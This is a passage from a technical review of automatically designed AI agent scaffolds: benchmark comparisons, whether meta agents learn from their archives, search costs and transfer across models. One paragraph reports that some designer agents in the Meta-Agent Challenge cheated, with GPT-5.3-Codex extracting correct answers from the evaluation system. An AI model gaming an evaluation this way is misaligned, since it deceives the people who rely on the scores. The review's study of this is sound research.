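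| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought | Best of 12 hand-designed agents | Random mix of modules | Meta Agent Search | AgentSquare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 0.485 | 0.519 | 0.533 | 0.521 | 0.607 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.405 | 0.567 | 0.620 | 0.543 | 0.695 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 0.697 | 0.776 | 0.704 | 0.754 | 0.781 |
| M3ToolEval (tool use) | 0.448 | 0.475 | 0.438 | 0.475 | 0.524 |
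| TravelPlanner (trips) | 0.487 | 0.540 | 0.563 | 0.373 | 0.583 |
| PDDL (strategy games) | 0.542 | 0.616 | 0.660 | 0.568 | 0.669 |

Meta Agent Search did better here than in the AFlow comparison, and it beat chain-of-thought on every benchmark except TravelPlanner. But it beat the best hand-designed agent only on WebShop, by 0.002, and tied with it on M3ToolEval. This is a demanding comparison, because picking the best of twelve agents on each benchmark also raises the score to beat.

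Random search, which put together published modules at random and kept the best combination, beat Meta Agent Search on four of the six benchmarks with GPT-4o and on all six with GPT-3.5. At least on these tasks, having good ready-made modules helped more than being free to write any program. On ALFWorld with GPT-3.5, Meta Agent Search scored 0.274, lower than all twelve hand-designed agents.

Shang and colleagues gave each search method the same number of rounds, but acknowledge that Meta Agent Search might need more because it searches a larger space. Their own searches with GPT-4o stopped after 8 to 18 rounds, fewer than the original 25 or 30. They also reused part of the Meta Agent Search code to write new modules. When they removed this step, AgentSquare's scores with GPT-4o fell on all six benchmarks, by 0.006 to 0.055. So having a model write code after seeing earlier designs and their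 scores helped, within a more restricted search.

Both comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method, who had little reason to get the best results from Meta Agent Search. The same could be said of Hu and colleagues and the hand-designed agents they tested against. Still, neither re-run produced a lead close to the 14 points reported on MGSM. Stronger executor models probably explain part of the difference. GPT-4o-mini got 92.7% on GSM8K with a single call, which leaves little for a scaffold to improve.

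Stronger models could also be better designers. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, tested this with coding agents built on models from the first half of 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Instead of running Meta Agent Search, each designer had 12 or 24 hours to develop one agent however it chose. It could submit drafts for testing and see which questions each draft got wrong. The subjects included mathematics, science and programming. Lu and colleagues limited time and model use during both development and the final test, so a designer could not win simply by making its agent call the model more often.

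Under these limits the designers rarely matched the human-built baselines, and the few that did mostly used proprietary models. Results also varied widely between runs of the same designer, so any conclusion from a single search needs caution. Some designers cheated, and in one ordinary run GPT-5.3-Codex extracted the correct answers from the evaluation system. The meta agent in the 2024 experiments had less opportunity to cheat because it only wrote a function and received a score.

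### From single questions to multi-step work

Hu and colleagues tested their agents only on single questions and list multi-step work in complex environments as a direction for future research. Testing in such environments is much more expensive. According to Shang and colleagues, evaluating even a simple chain-of-thought agent on ALFWorld with GPT-4o costs about $60, so 30 rounds would cost about $1,800, compared with about $300 for an entire search on MGSM.

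*Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system from Meta and Harvard, a coding agent that searches large codebases, edits files and runs commands. The researchers gave a meta agent a general description of the assistant they wanted, and it wrote the prompts, connected the tools and configured the main loop. The meta agent then tested the coding agent on a set of realistic tasks and revised it, repeating this until performance levelled off. As in Meta Agent Search, this process changes the agent being designed but not the designer. However, it refines one agent for one purpose, whereas Meta Agent Search collects many different designs.

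Wong and colleagues evaluated the result on SWE-Bench-Pro, where an agent has to resolve issues in real software projects with changes that pass the projects' tests. The public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks.

| Model | Other scaffold | Score | Confucius Code Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-Agent | 42.7% | 45.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | SWE-Agent | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Live-SWE-Agent | 45.8% | 52.7% |
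| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic's own | 52.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI's own | 56.0% | 59.0% |

The agent led in every comparison, by 2.3 to 9.1 points. The smallest lead was over Anthropic's own scaffold, and both company scores come from the companies' reports. An agent built with the help of a meta agent can therefore compete on long, practical tasks, but the results don't measure how much the meta agent contributed, because people designed the platform the agent runs on, including its system for summarising long histories, its note-taking and its tool interface. Measuring that contribution would require comparing the meta agent's configuration with one that engineers wrote by hand on the same platform.

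## Whether the meta agent learns from its archive

Hu and colleagues argue that Meta Agent Search does more than guess repeatedly, because the meta agent uses in-context learning to "learn to learn" and builds its later designs on its earlier ones. A study at Stanford tested this by hiding the archive of earlier agents from the meta agent, and the search did no worse. Whether the meta agent learns from the archive also affects whether the process is recursive, since the archive is the only part of the system that changes.

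### The stepping stones in the ARC search

The evidence for learning comes from the search on ARC. In round 3, the meta agent wrote an agent that produces several chain-of-thought answers, refines them and combines the best ones, and later designs often reused this pattern. In round 5 it introduced feedback from diverse sources, in round 11 experts who judge particular traits such as efficiency and simplicity, and in round 12 simulated human feedback. The best agent of the search, the Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent, contains all of these ideas.

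Hu and colleagues call these earlier ideas "stepping stones" and compare combining them to crossover in evolution, where offspring inherit parts from different parents. They add that the ideas did not score well immediately. A search that kept only its top scorers might therefore have thrown away parts it needed later, which is the usual argument for keeping weak but novel designs in an archive.

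The order of events shows that the meta agent could have taken these ideas from the archive, but not that the search would have done worse without them. GPT-4o might have produced the same ideas anyway, since its training data includes literature on agents and the archive was seeded with similar designs. For example, the pattern from round 3 is close to a combination of self-consistency and Self-Refine, both of which were in the archive before the search began.

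Tracing the best agent's ideas back to earlier agents is also a weak test. If most agents in a search recombine a small set of ideas, the low-scoring agents' ideas can be traced back in the same way. A better test would check whether agents that inherit more ideas score higher.

It is also unclear whether the three ideas about feedback produced the winning agent's score, because the printed code scrambles the feedback before the agent uses it.

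A record that keeps rising during the search is not evidence of learning either. Suppose the meta agent wrote 25 agents independently, with no memory of the earlier ones. The agent in round $k$ would then have a $1/k$ chance of being the best so far, so the expected number of record-setting agents, counting the first, is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{25} \approx 3.8.$$

A designer that learned nothing would still produce about four apparent breakthroughs.

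### Searches from an empty archive

Hu and colleagues also ran the search without any hand-designed agents in the archive, on every benchmark except ARC.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Search from an empty archive | Search from a seeded archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 65.8 | 73.9 | 79.4 |
| MGSM | 39.0 | 67.5 | 53.4 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.5 | 69.6 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 32.7 | 34.6 |

The unseeded searches still beat the best hand-designed agent on all four benchmarks, though the leads on MMLU and GPQA are within the margin of error. The seeded searches did clearly better than the unseeded ones on DROP and clearly worse on MGSM. Hu and colleagues suggest that, without established patterns to start from, the meta agent explored more varied ways of reasoning, which may be especially useful in mathematics. With only one search per starting point, luck is an equally good explanation.

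These runs show that the meta agent can design agents without human examples in its prompt, probably because GPT-4o learned about such designs in training. They don't show whether it learns during a search. The archive started empty but then grew as usual, so by round 30 the meta agent could read 29 of its own agents. To test for learning, the human examples would have to stay in the prompt and the new agents would have to be kept out of it.

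### Hiding the earlier agents

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, ran this test. They kept the original models and ran each search for 30 rounds. The archive started with seven hand-designed agents much like the original ones. The researchers then varied which archived agents the meta agent could read:

- Under the cumulative rule, it read every agent so far, as in Meta Agent Search.
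- Under the parallel rule, it read only the seven starting agents, in every round.
- Under the evolutionary rule, it read the seven agents with the highest scores so far.

The parallel rule draws all 30 agents from the same distribution, $M(A_0)$, where $A_0$ is the starting archive and $M$ is the meta agent. The search then keeps the best of the 30. No agent can influence a later one, so the meta agent can't learn from round to round.

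El and colleagues ran each rule three times on each of four benchmarks. From each run, they took the agent with the highest score on the validation questions and tested it on new questions, 160 for GPQA and 200 for each of the other benchmarks. They chose the best starting agent in the same way. The table gives the average test scores, with the published spreads in parentheses.

| Best agent from | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA | Average |
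|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting archive | 64.8 (1.3) | 38.4 (2.8) | 62.8 (2.3) | 30.0 (2.4) | **49.0** |
| Cumulative search | 71.9 (3.2) | 41.2 (4.8) | 66.2 (4.2) | 29.7 (2.7) | **52.2** |
| Parallel search | 72.6 (7.8) | 51.8 (7.6) | 67.8 (0.8) | 31.3 (0.0) | **55.9** |
| Evolutionary search | 73.2 (5.1) | 53.5 (2.0) | 65.8 (3.3) | 28.5 (3.1) | **55.2** |

The parallel rule beat the cumulative rule on every benchmark. Its average lead over the best starting agent was 6.9 points, compared with 3.2 for the cumulative rule, so the designer did better when it couldn't read its earlier work.

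The cumulative runs are also a fairly close replication of the original experiments, and they gave lower scores on all four benchmarks. The lead over the best hand-designed agent was 2.8 points on MGSM, compared with 14.4 in the original, and 7.1 on DROP, compared with 13.6. The replication used different and fewer test questions, but that alone probably doesn't explain the smaller lead on MGSM. The original MGSM search may have done unusually well by chance.

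### How much three runs can establish

Most of the difference between the cumulative and parallel rules comes from MGSM. Without it, the cumulative rule averages 55.9, the parallel rule 57.2, and the evolutionary rule 55.8.

El and colleagues don't explain what the spreads measure. If they are standard deviations across the three runs, the 10.6-point gap between the cumulative and parallel rules on MGSM has a 95% margin of about ±15 points, so it could be due to chance. The 12.3-point gap between the cumulative and evolutionary rules just exceeds its margin of about ±10 points. But it is the largest of the three pairwise gaps, and the largest of several noisy gaps is likely to be an overestimate.

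The evidence that the full archive does harm is therefore weak, but there is stronger evidence that it helps little. On the same assumption, the parallel rule leads the cumulative rule by an average of 3.6 ± 4.5 points, so the full archive could help by about one point at most. If the spreads are standard errors, it could help by about four points at most.

El and colleagues did not include ARC in their benchmarks, so nobody has run this test on the search that produced the stepping-stone story. An archive could be more useful on ARC, since agents can check their programs there and later agents might benefit from a good way of using those checks. But the original claim covers the method in general, and El and colleagues did not find the benefit on the benchmarks they tested.

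El and colleagues favour the evolutionary rule and conclude that selected ancestors help. The fairest test of this is a comparison with the parallel rule, because both prompts list seven agents and differ only in which seven. The evolutionary rule scored 0.7 points lower on average on the test questions. On the validation questions, its best agents scored 0.3 points higher, and its fifteen best agents averaged 1.9 points higher (53.1 compared with 51.2). Good examples may therefore have improved the typical agent a little, but they didn't produce a better top agent. Since only the top agent is used, this kind of learning has no practical value yet.

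The typical agent was much worse under the cumulative rule. The fifteen best agents averaged 44.0 on the validation questions and 20.7% on GPQA, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Some of those agents must have failed to return usable answers. A long prompt full of other programs may have led GPT-4o to write more faulty code.

The prompt's novelty requirement may also be a cause. Under the cumulative rule, the meta agent has to propose something different from the designs in a list that grows every round and contains 36 designs by round 30. If the simple, effective ideas come early, this requirement pushes the meta agent towards stranger ones. AFlow offers another explanation, that the meta agent loses track of which changes helped. Nobody has separated these effects, for example by keeping the full archive and dropping the novelty requirement.

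### Learning from unreliable scores

A designer can learn from its archive only if the scores there are informative. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that the scores are often uninformative. They compared Meta Agent Search with random sampling, in which a model writes 50 agents independently and the search keeps the one with the best validation score. They also tested ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate system for evolving programs with language models. The agents answered questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and could call GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, up to ten times per question.

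Every search picked an agent that did worse on the test questions than a plain majority vote over five or ten answers. The chosen agents' accuracy fell by more than 10% from the 2024 validation questions to the 2025 test questions, while the majority votes' accuracy fell by only about 5%. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain the smaller drop. The chosen agents' additional drop suggests that the searches had selected agents that had been lucky in validation. When Gideoni and colleagues retested these agents ten times per question instead of three, their validation scores fell too.

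Random sampling seemed to do best among the searches at first, but with ten repetitions it was indistinguishable from ShinkaEvolve. The comparison with Meta Agent Search is less even, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the random samples while the older GPT-4o designed the agents for Meta Agent Search. Gideoni and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as the meta agent, but it did worse, often writing agents that failed because they tried to draw plots or run code. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the scores are noisy than it is evidence about whether an archive helps.

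The original validation scores were noisy too. If two agents have true accuracies of 50% and 53% on MGSM, the better one would score higher on 128 validation questions only about 68% of the time, assuming independent errors. Using the same questions for both agents improves these odds somewhat, but a designer using these scores will still often base new agents on the worse of two similar ones.

*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) proposes archive regret as a measure of this problem. The measure compares the ten agents that score highest so far in a thorough evaluation on 300 questions with the ten that rank highest in a less thorough one. If the first ten average 60% in the thorough evaluation and the second ten average 57%, the regret at that point is 3 points. The published figure is the average regret over the whole search.

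Gideoni and colleagues estimate that cutting the standard deviation of an AIME 2025 score to half a point would take more than 60 attempts at each question, over twenty times the usual computation. They propose scoring every agent roughly and then retesting only the most promising ones. They estimate that retesting the top 20% takes about half as much computation as testing every agent thoroughly. With this procedure, and a selection rule that compares whole sets of results instead of averages, random sampling found an agent about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. The designer had no archive to read, and the improvement came from choosing more carefully among independent designs.

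In the Meta-Agent Challenge, newer models had many hours to develop one agent. Lu and colleagues found that the top agents for reasoning tasks were simple, although under the stepping-stone account we would expect the best agents to combine many inherited ideas. The top agents sampled several answers in parallel and took a majority vote, with varied prompts so that the answers didn't all repeat one mistake. They also ran code and adjusted how much time they used. None of them used tree search or divided the work between a planner and workers. The successful designers tested their drafts sparingly and thought for longer between tests. Keeping a design simple wasn't enough, since weak designers often settled on a minimal agent too soon and stopped.

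### How alike the agents are

A search produces 30 agents, but normally only one is used. The other 29 might be valuable if they solved different questions, since a program could then send each question to the agent most likely to answer it correctly. El and colleagues therefore measured how similarly the agents behave by comparing which questions each one answered correctly.

Their measure is cosine similarity. When every answer is simply right or wrong, it works out as

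$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{number of questions both agents get right}}{\sqrt{k_1 k_2}},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of questions that each agent gets right. If two agents each solve 40 questions and have 30 of them in common, their similarity is 30/40, or 0.75. It is 1 if they solve exactly the same questions and 0 if they have none in common.

El and colleagues found low diversity overall. Agents from the evolutionary rule were generally the least varied, as expected if the designer keeps reading the same successful programs. Those from the parallel rule were slightly more varied, and those from the cumulative rule were the most varied.

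But this measure makes accurate agents look similar, as El and colleagues acknowledge. If two agents have the same accuracy $p$ and their successes are independent, their expected similarity is about $p$. Two such agents with 70% accuracy would score about 0.7, and two with 40% accuracy about 0.4. Some of the apparent variety under the cumulative rule may therefore be due to its agents' lower accuracy. The researchers checked their results with a second measure, which also counts the questions that both agents get wrong, and found similar trends.

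They also measured coverage, the share of questions that at least one agent answers correctly. For each rule, they pooled all 90 agents from the three runs.

| Benchmark | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 96.6 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| MGSM | 89.1 | 95.3 | 93.0 |
| MMLU | 99.2 | 97.7 | 99.2 |
| GPQA | 91.9 | 94.4 | 91.9 |
| **Average** | **94.2** | **95.9** | **94.4** |

The parallel rule had the highest average coverage, so reading earlier agents didn't help the designer's agents cover more questions either. However, the differences are small, and the high figures for MMLU and GPQA mean little. With four options per question, ten agents guessing at random would together cover $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%, of the questions.

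Guessing can't explain the result on MGSM, where the answer is a number. The best parallel agent in each run solved 56.2% of the validation questions on average, while at least one agent in the pool solved 95.3%. Some of that gap comes from giving GPT-3.5 ninety chances at each question, since ninety runs of one agent would also solve more questions between them than a single run. To benefit from the rest of the gap, a program would have to pick the right agent for each question, and El and colleagues didn't build one.

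### When a search pays for itself

Hu and colleagues paid about $500 up front for a search on ARC and about $300 for one on each of the other four benchmarks, or about $1,700 in total. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that a $300 search tests about 50 agents, including repaired versions, or about $6 per test. Prices have since fallen. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-4o-mini cost less than a third as much as GPT-3.5 and performed better, so using it could have cut the bill by about two thirds.

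The archive adds to the cost of design. Under the cumulative rule, the prompt lists 7 agents in the first round and 36 in the thirtieth. With one prompt per round, that adds up to 645 agent listings over the whole search, compared with 210 under either of the other rules. El and colleagues found that the cost of designing each new agent rose steadily under the cumulative rule and stayed flat under the other two. The cumulative agents were also the most expensive to run, followed by the evolutionary, parallel and hand-designed agents.

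To decide whether a search is worthwhile, El and colleagues compare the cost of each correct answer. Let $C_0$ be the cost of the search, $c$ the cost of running an agent on one question and $a$ its accuracy, with the subscript $d$ for the designed agent and $h$ for the hand-made one. The hand-made agent costs $c_h/a_h$ per correct answer. After $n$ questions, the designed agent has cost $C_0 + n c_d$ and given $n a_d$ correct answers. The two are equally economical when

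$$\frac{C_0 + n c_d}{n a_d} = \frac{c_h}{a_h},$$

and solving for $n$ gives the break-even point:

$$n = \frac{C_0}{\dfrac{a_d c_h}{a_h} - c_d}.$$

This is positive only if $a_d/a_h > c_d/c_h$, so the search must raise accuracy by a larger factor than it raises the running cost. Otherwise, each correct answer from the designed agent costs at least as much as one from the hand-made agent, even before counting the search, and no amount of use recovers $C_0$.

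In a made-up example, a search costs $300 and raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, a factor of 1.25. The hand-made agent costs 4 cents per question and the designed one 4.5 cents, a factor of 1.125. The denominator is 1.25 × 4 − 4.5 = 0.5 cents, so the break-even point is 300/0.005 = 60,000 questions. At that point, both agents cost about 6.7 cents per correct answer, including the cost of the search. If the designed agent cost 5 cents per question, the denominator would be zero and the search would never pay for itself, despite the 15-point gain in accuracy.

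El and colleagues found that the parallel rule broke even at about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU. It did not break even on MGSM or GPQA, and the other two rules, including the original way of using the archive, did not break even on any benchmark.

The MGSM result is surprising because accuracy rose most there. If the calculation uses the test scores above, the parallel rule raised accuracy on MGSM by a factor of 1.35, so the designed agent must have cost at least 35% more per question than the best starting agent. On DROP, accuracy rose by a factor of only 1.12, but the running cost must have risen even less. Meta Agent Search scores agents on accuracy and ignores cost, so it does not favor agents that meet the break-even condition.

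As El and colleagues point out, the cost of a correct answer is a good standard for tasks where someone can check answers cheaply and try again after a wrong one. But a hospital that gets one attempt at a diagnosis may be willing to pay twice as much for a few more points of accuracy. The calculation also leaves out the cost of designing hand-made agents, which is fair for published methods that anyone can copy. For a new task without a ready-made agent, though, $300 would buy only a few hours of an engineer's time.

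It also counts the full $300 cost of the search against one benchmark and one executor model. If the agent kept its advantage on other benchmarks or with other models, the same $300 would cover many more questions.

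## Whether discovered agents keep their advantage on other models

Hu and colleagues tested three ARC agents discovered with GPT-3.5 on three other models. One agent beat every hand-designed agent on all three models. A different agent, which had scored highest on GPT-3.5, did no better than the hand-designed Self-Refine on two of them. In later studies, scaffolds designed with one model usually helped other models too, but the gains ranged from almost nothing to 40 points.

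### The test on three other models

Hu and colleagues took the three agents with the highest test accuracy on GPT-3.5 and ran them unchanged on Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran the five hand-designed agents on the same models. Self-consistency had been the best of the five on GPT-3.5, but Self-Refine was the best on each new model, tied with Quality-Diversity on GPT-4o.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
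|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 6.0 ± 2.7 | 4.3 ± 2.2 | 17.7 ± 4.4 | 25.3 ± 5.0 |
| Best hand-designed agent | 8.0 ± 3.2 | 6.3 ± 2.8 | 23.0 ± 5.2 | 39.3 ± 5.5 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent | 13.7 ± 3.9 | 5.0 ± 2.5 | 30.0 ± 5.2 | 38.7 ± 5.5 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement Agent | 13.3 ± 3.8 | 8.3 ± 3.2 | 32.3 ± 8.9 | 39.7 ± 5.5 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent | 12.7 ± 3.9 | 9.7 ± 3.3 | 37.0 ± 5.3 | 48.3 ± 5.7 |

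Changing the model affected scores more than changing the scaffold. Chain-of-thought on Sonnet, with one model call per puzzle, scored almost twice as high as the best discovered agent on GPT-3.5, which makes up to 41 calls per puzzle.

On each model in the table, at least one discovered agent beats all the hand-designed ones. This is a narrower result than Hu and colleagues' claim that the discovered agents "consistently outperform the hand-designed agents, with a substantial gap". On the new models, the top agent is always the Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent. With the published intervals combined, its lead is 3.4 ± 4.3 points on Haiku, 14.0 ± 7.4 on GPT-4o and 9.0 ± 7.9 on Sonnet. The lead on Haiku could easily be chance, and the one on Sonnet is less secure than it looks, because the published ARC intervals are too narrow.

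Not all the discovered agents kept their lead. The Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent, which scored highest on GPT-3.5, scored 1.3 points below Self-Refine on Haiku and 0.6 below it on Sonnet. These gaps are too small to show that it is worse, but its 5.7-point lead had disappeared. The Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement Agent was only 0.4 points ahead on Sonnet.

The agents' ranking on GPT-3.5 didn't carry over either, and was exactly reversed on all three new models. But the agents scored within a point of one another on GPT-3.5, with margins of error of almost 4 points each, so that ranking meant very little. The agreement among the new models is more informative, because three random rankings of three agents would all match only 1 time in 36. The Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent may have been the best design all along, with GPT-3.5 solving too few puzzles for the difference to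 appear.

This matters to anyone who wants to search on a cheap model and use the result on a better one. Moving only the GPT-3.5 winner would have gained 7.0 points on GPT-4o and nothing on the other two models. Finding the better agent required testing a shortlist of agents on the new model, which still costs much less than running a new search there.

### Whether stronger models need simpler feedback

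Hu and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to differences in how well the models judge their own work. They think GPT-3.5 is poor at evaluating and refining answers, so it needs the elaborate feedback of the Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent, while more advanced models do better with the simpler feedback and extra rounds of refinement in the Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent.

Better models seem to get more out of criticising their own work. Self-Refine is a simple feedback loop, and its lead over chain-of-thought grew from 0.7 points on GPT-3.5 to 2.0 on Haiku, 5.3 on GPT-4o and 14.0 on Sonnet.

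There is much less evidence that GPT-3.5 needs elaborate feedback. On that model, the agent with elaborate feedback led the simpler one by 1.0 ± 5.5 points, which is no evidence of a difference. The Haiku results also count against the explanation. With chain-of-thought, Haiku did slightly worse than GPT-3.5, so it wasn't a more advanced model on these puzzles, yet the simpler agent led by 4.7 points on it. And if the elaborate agent scrambled its feedback as the printed code does, GPT-3.5 can hardly have benefited from the details.

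The two agents also differ in more than their feedback, so comparing them can't settle the matter. A proper test would take a single agent and make two versions of it. One would refine its programs using only the results on the example grids, and the other would also receive comments from critics whose roles work. Both would get the same number of refinements, and the simple version would get extra attempts to make up for the critics' calls. If $s_e(m)$ is the score of the elaborate version on model $m$ and $s_b(m)$ that of the basic one, the explanation predicts

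$$s_e(m) - s_b(m) > 0 \text{ for weak models}, \qquad s_e(m) - s_b(m) < 0 \text{ for strong ones}.$$

The test would need far more than 60 puzzles, because margins of 4 to 8 points would hide most plausible effects.

### What changing the model controls for

The three agents may have been selected partly because of lucky answers from GPT-3.5. Running them on a new model, such as Sonnet, removes some of that luck because those answers don't carry over.

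However, every model is tested on the same 60 puzzles. If many of them happen to suit one agent's approach, that agent could keep its advantage on every model but lose it on new puzzles. A later paper, *HarnessCompass* (2026), developed a scaffold (often called a "harness" in recent papers) with GPT-5.4 and then ran it unchanged on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scaffold raised Sonnet's score by 8.0 points on the tasks used in the search (68.0% to 76.0%) but by only 3.4 points on tasks kept out of it (70.2% to 73.6%). This difference may be chance, because the overall averages imply that the search tasks were only about a tenth of the total. But we would also expect it if a scaffold adapts to its tasks as well as to its model.

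The Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent scored highest of the three agents on Haiku, GPT-4o and Sonnet, so it matters little that it was picked as the winner only after the scores were in. Someone who had chosen it by the Haiku scores alone would then have seen it lead by 14.0 and 9.0 points on the other two models.

GPT-4o wrote all three agents, and each had its largest lead on GPT-4o, perhaps because a model writes prompts that suit it. Having a Claude model design the agents would test this. Hu and colleagues didn't run a search directly on Sonnet or GPT-4o, so it is unclear how much better an agent designed for those models would have been.

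### The Darwin Gödel Machine on other models

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Lu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on longer programming tasks. It describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the variants in an archive. The researchers ran one search on SWE-bench, a set of issues from real software projects, and another on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They then compared the original agent with the best one found, using models that had not attempted the tasks during the search.

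| Benchmark | Executor model | Original agent | Best discovered agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
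| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from both benchmarks that the improvements carry over to other models, and the SWE-bench results support this. With 200 tasks per score, the gain on o3-mini has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is probably real, and the gain on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much too large to be due to chance. o3-mini is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, so a scaffold developed with a different kind of model can still help a reasoning model.

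On Polyglot, by contrast, more than nine tenths of the gain vanished. Both Claude models did better with the original agent than o3-mini did with the discovered one. A plausible explanation is that the search found ways around difficulties that o3-mini had with the original agent but the Claude models did not. Nobody has checked this, for instance by adding the discovered changes one at a time on each model.

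The original agent was also very basic. Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave it only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. The search on SWE-bench added tools for viewing selected lines and replacing specific text, and it had the agent make several attempts and choose the best. These changes would probably help most models that have to edit large files. With the original agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0%, below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 20.0%, which suggests that something in that agent was limiting the newer model. Removing such a limit can raise a score greatly even if the new design is not unusually good.

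### Scaffolds on the models of 2026

Automatically designed scaffolds can also move from a strong model to a weak one, but some then have almost no advantage over a hand-made agent. *AutoSaddler* (2026) tested scaffolds developed with Claude Opus 4.6 on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, using GAIA2, a benchmark for digital assistants. The hand-made default agent solved 30.0% of the tasks. A scaffold from the paper's own method solved 35.6%, while scaffolds from two rival methods, GEPA and Meta-Harness, solved 31.4% and 30.2%.

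By contrast, *Meta-Harness* (2026) reports that its scaffolds carried over to unseen models in mathematics and predicts that they will remain useful on future, stronger models. Like Meta Agent Search, the method did better in its inventors' tests than in a competitor's comparison, though the two Meta-Harness evaluations also covered different subjects.

Whether a scaffold helps a new model may depend on how the model uses it. *HarnessTTT* (2026) developed scaffolds for scientific discovery with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and tried them on five others. The average score over eleven tasks rose on all five, by 1.2 to 13.4 points. Qwen-235B gained the most and also called the scaffold's custom tools most often, about 20 times per 100 turns. GPT-5.3 called them half as often and gained 5.7 points. This pattern makes sense because a model can't benefit from a tool it doesn't call, but the figures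 are rough because there was only one search per model.

A scaffold with a good strategy can fail on a new model because a previously harmless design choice makes the prompt too long. The method in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) produced a scaffold that puts all of its notes back into the prompt at every turn, with no limit on their length. When moved to GPT-5.6 Luna, the scaffold finished every task on one benchmark but not on another. On the tasks that all the scaffolds finished, the results were consistent with a strategy that carries over, but counting unfinished tasks as failures changed the scaffolds' ranking.

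Better models usually score higher with any reasonable scaffold, so higher accuracy on a better model does not show that a scaffold kept its advantage. *Global Optimization and Inference-Time Region Grafting for Agentic Workflows* (2026), for example, describes a workflow developed with GPT-4o-mini whose accuracy generally rose when Claude Haiku and then Claude Sonnet ran it. Testing whether the workflow kept its advantage requires also running a simpler agent on each model, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

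### Why strong models leave less to gain

A new scaffold solves some tasks that the old one failed, and fails some that the old one solved. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, express the balance in a simple formula. Let $p_0$ be the share of tasks the old scaffold solves, $r$ the chance that the new one solves a task the old one failed, and $q$ the chance that it fails a task the old one solved. The change in the score is

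$$\Delta = (1 - p_0)\,r - p_0\,q,$$

so the new scaffold helps only if

$$\frac{q}{r} < \frac{1 - p_0}{p_0}.$$

On ARC with GPT-3.5, the best hand-designed agent solved 8.0% of the puzzles, so it failed 11.5 puzzles for every one it solved. A new agent could fail the puzzles that agent had solved at eleven times the rate at which it solved the others and still score higher overall. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where Self-Refine solved 39.3%, the limit is about 1.5 times. An elaborate agent that often replaces correct answers with wrong ones could therefore do well on GPT-3.5 and lose its lead on Sonnet without any change in how it works.

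For current models the limit is often below 1. Xia and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. With a minimal scaffold it solved 73.2% of the tasks, which puts the limit at 0.37. A scaffold from Meta-Harness, developed on other programming tasks, gained 12.7 points from rescued tasks but lost 16.8 from spoiled ones, so the score fell to 69.0%. The method that Xia and colleagues developed rescued about as many tasks but lost only 9.7 points, so the score rose to 76.4%. Some tasks would switch in each direction even with the same scaffold, because an agent doesn't solve the same tasks on every run. This experiment changed the benchmark and kept the model, but the arithmetic is the same when the model changes.

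Stronger models may also be able to do unaided what weaker models needed a scaffold to do. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent with a pair in which one agent plans and the other executes. The pair had a modest advantage with weaker models, mainly on tasks with several dependent steps, but almost none with Claude Opus 4.6. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), one agent playing all the roles in a single conversation matched or slightly beat automatically designed teams, at lower cost. The committees and expert panels that GPT-4o often designed may therefore be among the parts least worth carrying over.

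Scaffolds can still greatly improve a recent small model's performance. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% on four benchmarks when called directly, and scaffolds written by other models raised this by 27.5 points on average. With the best scaffold, it did better than a much larger model without one. The gains were largest where the scaffold could do part of the reasoning in ordinary code, which gives the same result whichever model calls it.

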